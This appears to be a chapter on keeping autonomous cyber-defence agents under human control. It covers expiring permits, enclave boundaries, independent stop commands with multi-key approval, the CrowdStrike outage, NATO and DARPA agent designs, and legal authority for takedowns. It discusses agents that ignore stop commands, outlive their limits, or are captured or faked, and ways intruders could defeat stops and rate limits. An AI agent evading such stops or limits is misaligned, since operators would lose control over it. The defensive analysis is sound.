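Expiry times remove agents that operators have forgotten or can no longer reach. The digital ants have an age limit for this purpose, but each ant carries its own age in its packet. If an error or an intruder keeps resetting that age, the ant could keep running indefinitely. It is safer for the host to keep the time and run an agent only while the agent has a valid permit from the operators.

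If permits last one hour, every copy should stop within an hour after the operators stop renewing them. This works even if a changed agent ignores commands to stop, provided the host enforces the permit. However, an intruder who blocks renewals for an hour also switches off the defence. Longer permits reduce this danger but give a faulty agent more time to do harm. Welchia also had an expiry date, but it was months away when the worm disrupted the US Navy's network.

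### Enclave boundaries and reversible actions

An enclave boundary keeps an agent off machines whose owner has not agreed to run it. The Sergeant's list of machines is a basic boundary, but one wrong entry could send ants to somebody else's computer. Giving each enclave its own cryptographic keys is safer. If a laptop moves to another organisation's network, the Sentinels there will reject its ants because the ants do not have that enclave's key.

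Boundaries also restrict the search, because the ants cannot reach an intruder outside the enclave. An intruder who can edit the list could remove an infected machine from it. A second program could compare the list with the machines that are sending traffic and report any that are missing from the list.

Within the boundary, operators can restrict the software to actions they can undo. It might move a suspicious file to a protected folder instead of deleting it, or block a connection for 30 minutes instead of permanently. If the software wrongly blocks two machines a day and staff take four hours to review each case, permanent blocks put machines out of use for a total of eight hours a day. Blocks that expire after 30 minutes reduce this to one hour. But an intruder who knows the rule can wait half an hour and try again.

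A technically reversible action can still have permanent effects. An operator can reconnect a furnace controller in seconds, but the furnace may already have cooled and damaged its contents. A hospital can restore access to patient records, but it cannot undo a treatment that staff gave without them.

The damage also depends on what the software blocks. Jansen and colleagues compared three ways to contain an attack: isolating the attacking machine, isolating its target, and blocking every route between the two. Suppose an infected computer on a hospital ward attacks the records server. Isolating the server would cut off records for the whole hospital, while isolating the computer would affect only its users. Blocking the routes between them might leave the computer usable for other work, but also able to attack other machines.

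Jansen and colleagues noted that the third method never has to interrupt more legitimate traffic than the others. Isolating either machine also blocks every route between them, so the best way to block those routes interrupts no more legitimate traffic than isolation does.

Fink and Oehmen's scenario for the digital ants uses a stricter rule. It assumes that automatic responses carry "no penalty for false positives" and that people always have a role in decisions. Collecting more evidence can meet this rule if it uses little computing power, but isolating a machine cannot. The rule therefore doesn't specify what the software should do when a worm spreads faster than people can decide.

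### How much authority to give each response

Operators can answer that question separately for each kind of machine. Let F be the harm from isolating a healthy machine, and D the extra damage from waiting for approval during a genuine attack. If staff would isolate the machine anyway once they had confirmed the attack, automatic isolation causes less expected harm when

chance that the alert is genuine > F ÷ (F + D)

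The following figures are invented:

| Machine | Harm from needless isolation (F) | Damage from waiting (D) | Isolate automatically above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office laptop | 1 | 20 | 5% |
| Hospital records server | 300 | 700 | 30% |
| Furnace controller | 5,000 | 1,000 | 83% |

The software could therefore isolate a laptop on weak evidence, but it would need near certainty or a person's approval to isolate the furnace controller. If staff respond quickly enough to halve the damage from waiting, the threshold for the records server rises from 30% to 46%.

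The formula treats each machine separately, so it does not prevent one bad rule from isolating thousands of laptops. A limit on the total helps, such as letting the software isolate up to ten machines an hour before it needs approval for more. This would contain a widespread false alarm, but it could also stop the defence from keeping up with a real worm. An attacker could use up the limit by causing false alarms on ten unimportant machines before beginning the main attack.

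Graded authority also gives attackers who learn that the software never isolates furnace controllers a reason to work from one. Machines exempt from isolation need closer monitoring and staff who can reach them quickly.

### An independent stop

A stop mechanism should work even if the agents ignore their instructions, so it has to rely on something outside them, such as the operating system, a network switch or a separate program with higher privileges. Shoch and Hupp stopped their worm at Xerox with a packet, but this method was less independent because the worm's own segments had to receive the packet and respond.

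An intruder who can send the stop command can disable the whole defence. Digital signatures prevent simple forgery. Each command also needs a unique number or a time limit, so that an intruder cannot record a genuine one and send it again later. Requiring two people to approve the stop protects against a single stolen key, but makes the stop slower.

Suppose five people hold keys, each key has a 2% chance of being stolen in a year, and each person is reachable within five minutes 70% of the time. If these chances are independent:

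| Approvals needed | Chance that an intruder gets enough keys in a year | Chance of reaching enough people in five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.6% | 99.8% |
| 2 | 0.4% | 96.9% |

The second approval reduces the risk of a malicious stop by a factor of 25 and delays about three more emergencies in every hundred. Operators can reduce the damage further by providing two commands. The command to suspend responses such as isolation but keep the detectors running might need one approval, while the command to shut down everything would need two.

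Stopping the agents does not undo what they have done. Blocked connections may stay blocked, and crashed machines may not restart. Operators therefore need a record of every action and a way to reverse it that does not rely on their usual network connection, which the defence may have cut.

### The CrowdStrike outage and staged release

The July 2024 outage at customers of CrowdStrike, a US security company, shows why people may stop software too late. CrowdStrike's Falcon product runs a sensor program on each protected computer. On 19 July at 04:09 UTC, the company released a content update to collect data on possible new attack techniques. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes the release as part of regular operations.

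The update made the sensor look for a 21st input value when the surrounding code supplied only 20. The sensor then read invalid memory, which crashed Windows. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million Windows computers. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many machines that had already crashed could not start normally and needed repair by hand.

In Britain, the Emis Web system used by more than half of general medical practices went down, according to a timeline in Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that about 99% of Windows sensors were back online by 29 July, ten days after the update's release.

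The outage shows that protective software with high privileges can do as much damage as an attack if the same error reaches every machine at once, although it was not caused by an autonomous agent responding wrongly to an attack. It also shows a weakness in relying on fixed code, because the data in the update was enough on its own to expose a fault in the installed program that interpreted it. A badly chosen parameter in a digital ant could in principle do the same.

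In staged release, a company sends an update to a small "canary" group first and to larger groups only if the first has no problems. CrowdStrike (2024) promised to release content updates this way, monitor them more closely and test how to reverse them. In August 2024, the company reported in its *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* that it had finished adding deployment layers and acceptance checks. It also wanted to use staged release to catch sudden increases in false detections (TechTarget, *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*), so the method suits changes to detection rules as well as program code.

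If CrowdStrike had first sent the July update to one in 1,000 of the affected computers, and somebody had noticed the crashes before the next stage, about 8,500 computers would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. Rare faults are harder to catch. If a fault affects one computer in 10,000, a group of 8,500 has only a 57% chance of including at least one that fails. A 95% chance would require about 30,000 computers.

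If an update goes out in four stages an hour apart, the last group receives it three hours after the first. In the Code Red model, an unchecked worm spreads from 0.1% to 91% of its targets between its second and fifth hours. Operators can avoid part of this delay by testing standard responses in advance, such as a rule that blocks one port, so that in an emergency they only have to switch one on.

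An attacker might also crash a few machines in the test group, which could make a sound update look faulty and delay it for everyone else. Choosing a new, varied group for each release makes this harder.

### How NATO and DARPA set limits for agents

Military planners have considered agents that must work where people cannot supervise them. *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0* (Kott, Théron and colleagues, 2019) describes a NATO research group's design for software that defends the computers on a vehicle, ship or drone. The enemy may be jamming the radio, and the crew may have neither the time nor the skill to remove malware. The design would let a remote controller observe and direct the agent and update its software, but the group acknowledges that communication will often be impossible.

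The agent may delete or quarantine software only under rules of engagement, and only on its host computer. It may copy or move itself only between friendly computers, and only in exceptional, clearly specified conditions. Kott and colleagues warn that it might still "break" a friendly computer or destroy important data. They argue that commanders must weigh this risk against the death or destruction the enemy could cause if the agent did nothing.

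In one example, a parked vehicle picks up malware from maintenance equipment. One agent detects the malware scanning the vehicle's network and alerts the agents on other systems. When the malware changes a file on the battle management system, an agent there starts diagnostics. The communication system then requires higher privileges for configuration changes. The agents do not isolate the vehicle's systems, begin recovery or alert the maintenance team until later.

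The gradual response is sensible, but the vehicle never left its parking area, so isolation caused little disruption. On a moving vehicle, the same step could interfere with steering or communications. Kott and colleagues recognise that agents may then have to continue a mission with some systems impaired, but they do not say exactly how much authority each action would require.

They also reject the comparison with "good viruses", because their agent would spread only between authorised machines and only in military settings. Restricting it to authorised machines is a real limit. The military setting is a weaker reason, since the US Navy's experience with Welchia shows that well-meant software can harm military networks too when it spreads.

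The agent is also hard to supervise because it must hide from enemy malware. It may have to avoid communicating with other agents, and the less it communicates, the less its controller can check. Kott and colleagues want the agent to report evidence of its trustworthiness when asked. A security chip can check the agent's software when the computer starts, but they acknowledge that this check does not detect attacks made while the software is running. They also warn that a captured agent could teach others to make bad decisions, and that an enemy could introduce fake agents to influence the group.

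DARPA proposed a more intrusive kind of agent in *Harnessing Autonomy for Countering Cyber-adversary Systems (HACCS)* (2017), which asked researchers for software to remove botnets (collections of hijacked computers). Keromytis's *Harnessing Autonomy for Countering Cyberadversary Systems (HACCS)* (2017) described the aim as operating on neutral systems at the scale of the internet. The agents would enter through known vulnerabilities, even if the owners did not know about the infection or help remove it. DARPA required the work to respect privacy and other legal authorities.

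| | NATO design | HACCS |
|---|---|---|
| Where the agent works | Friendly military computers | Infected networks belonging to third parties |
| How it arrives | A person or authorised process installs it | It exploits a known vulnerability |
| Movement between machines | Exceptional | A normal part of the task, within set limits |
| Main form of control | Rules of engagement, with remote control when possible | Rules of operation and conditions for stopping |
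| Stealth | Essential | Not a priority |

DARPA wanted the agents to avoid forbidden networks and devices, limit their movement and leave cleanly when they had finished or found no botnet. It also wanted formal verification, which uses mathematics to prove that a program meets stated requirements. The targets rose over three phases of 16 months:

| Target | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
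| Accuracy in detecting botnets and identifying devices | 80% | 90% | 95% |
| Simulated network layouts in which the agents work | 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Share of agent code verified | 30% | 75% | 95% |
| Rules of operation | – | Formally specified | Formally verified |

These were goals in a call for proposals, so they do not show what the programme achieved. Even the final targets would leave considerable risk. Suppose 1% of networks contain a botnet and the 95% accuracy applies equally to infected and clean networks. Among a million networks, the software would correctly flag 9,500 and wrongly flag 49,500, so about 84% of the flagged networks would be clean. An agent that entered a clean network would have broken into it, even if it left promptly.

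Verification has limits too. A serious error could be in the remaining 5% of the code. A proof cannot show that the rules are wise, or that the software has correctly identified a device as an office printer and not a medical instrument. DARPA sensibly asked for exploits that would stay safe even after such a mistake, but this is hard to test on every device connected to the internet.

### Who may authorise action on other people's machines

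An organisation can authorise agents on its own computers, and a contract can allow them on a customer's or supplier's computers too. Without the owner's consent, a defender needs legal authority, however well the agent works. Courts and legislatures have begun to grant that authority in specific circumstances.

In January 2025 the US Department of Justice announced that the FBI had deleted a version of the PlugX malware from about 4,258 computers and networks in the United States. The department attributed this version to hackers working for the Chinese government. French authorities led the international operation with Sekoia.io, a French security company that had found a way to make the malware delete itself.

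The malware already contacted a server for instructions, and one of its built-in commands made it delete itself, so the FBI did not have to break into the computers through a new vulnerability. After testing showed that the command did not affect the computers' legitimate functions or collect their contents, the FBI sent it to infected machines. It then arranged for internet providers to notify the owners.

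A federal court in Pennsylvania authorised the American part of the operation through nine warrants. The first was issued in August 2024 and the last expired on 3 January 2025. The warrants provided an outside check and set a specific task and an end date, and the deletion command did not spread or change. A judge would find it much harder to assess a swarm that chooses its own route and adapts its actions.

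The operation took months, so the same procedure could not stop a worm that spreads in minutes. Deleting PlugX did not protect a computer from reinfection, for instance by a USB drive that still carried the malware. American warrants covered only computers in the United States, and other countries needed their own legal basis.

Japan's parliament passed an active cyber defence law in May 2025 that gives the police and the Self-Defense Forces a standing power to enter and neutralise servers used in serious attacks. An independent commission normally has to approve the action beforehand, but in an emergency officials can act first and inform the commission afterwards. The government planned to have the whole system running in 2027.

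The emergency rule allows a faster response than the PlugX warrants did, but the commission may discover a mistake only after it has caused damage. If the server is abroad, a Japanese decision does not replace the other country's consent. The law requires officials to consult the foreign minister before acting against such a server, which may prevent a diplomatic dispute but takes time.

Neither model gives private companies a general right to send agents into other people's computers. A company that finds an infected machine outside its own network can block its traffic and notify the owner, the internet provider or the police.

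### Official guidance for critical infrastructure

Owners of power stations, waterworks and factories face stricter safety requirements, even on their own machines. In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the Australian Signals Directorate and partner agencies published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers and devices that control physical equipment.

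The agencies advised operators to keep people responsible for safety and to make sure an AI system can fail without disrupting critical operations. They wrote that operators should almost certainly not let large language models make safety decisions in industrial systems. The guidance is not legally binding, and it covers AI in these systems generally, not just for network defence.

Under this advice, a water company could let a language-model agent examine alerts and suggest that staff isolate a pump controller. Staff would decide, and the pump would need a way to keep running or shut down safely if the agent or its network failed. The company could let simpler software block an office laptop automatically, because a mistake there would not affect the water supply.
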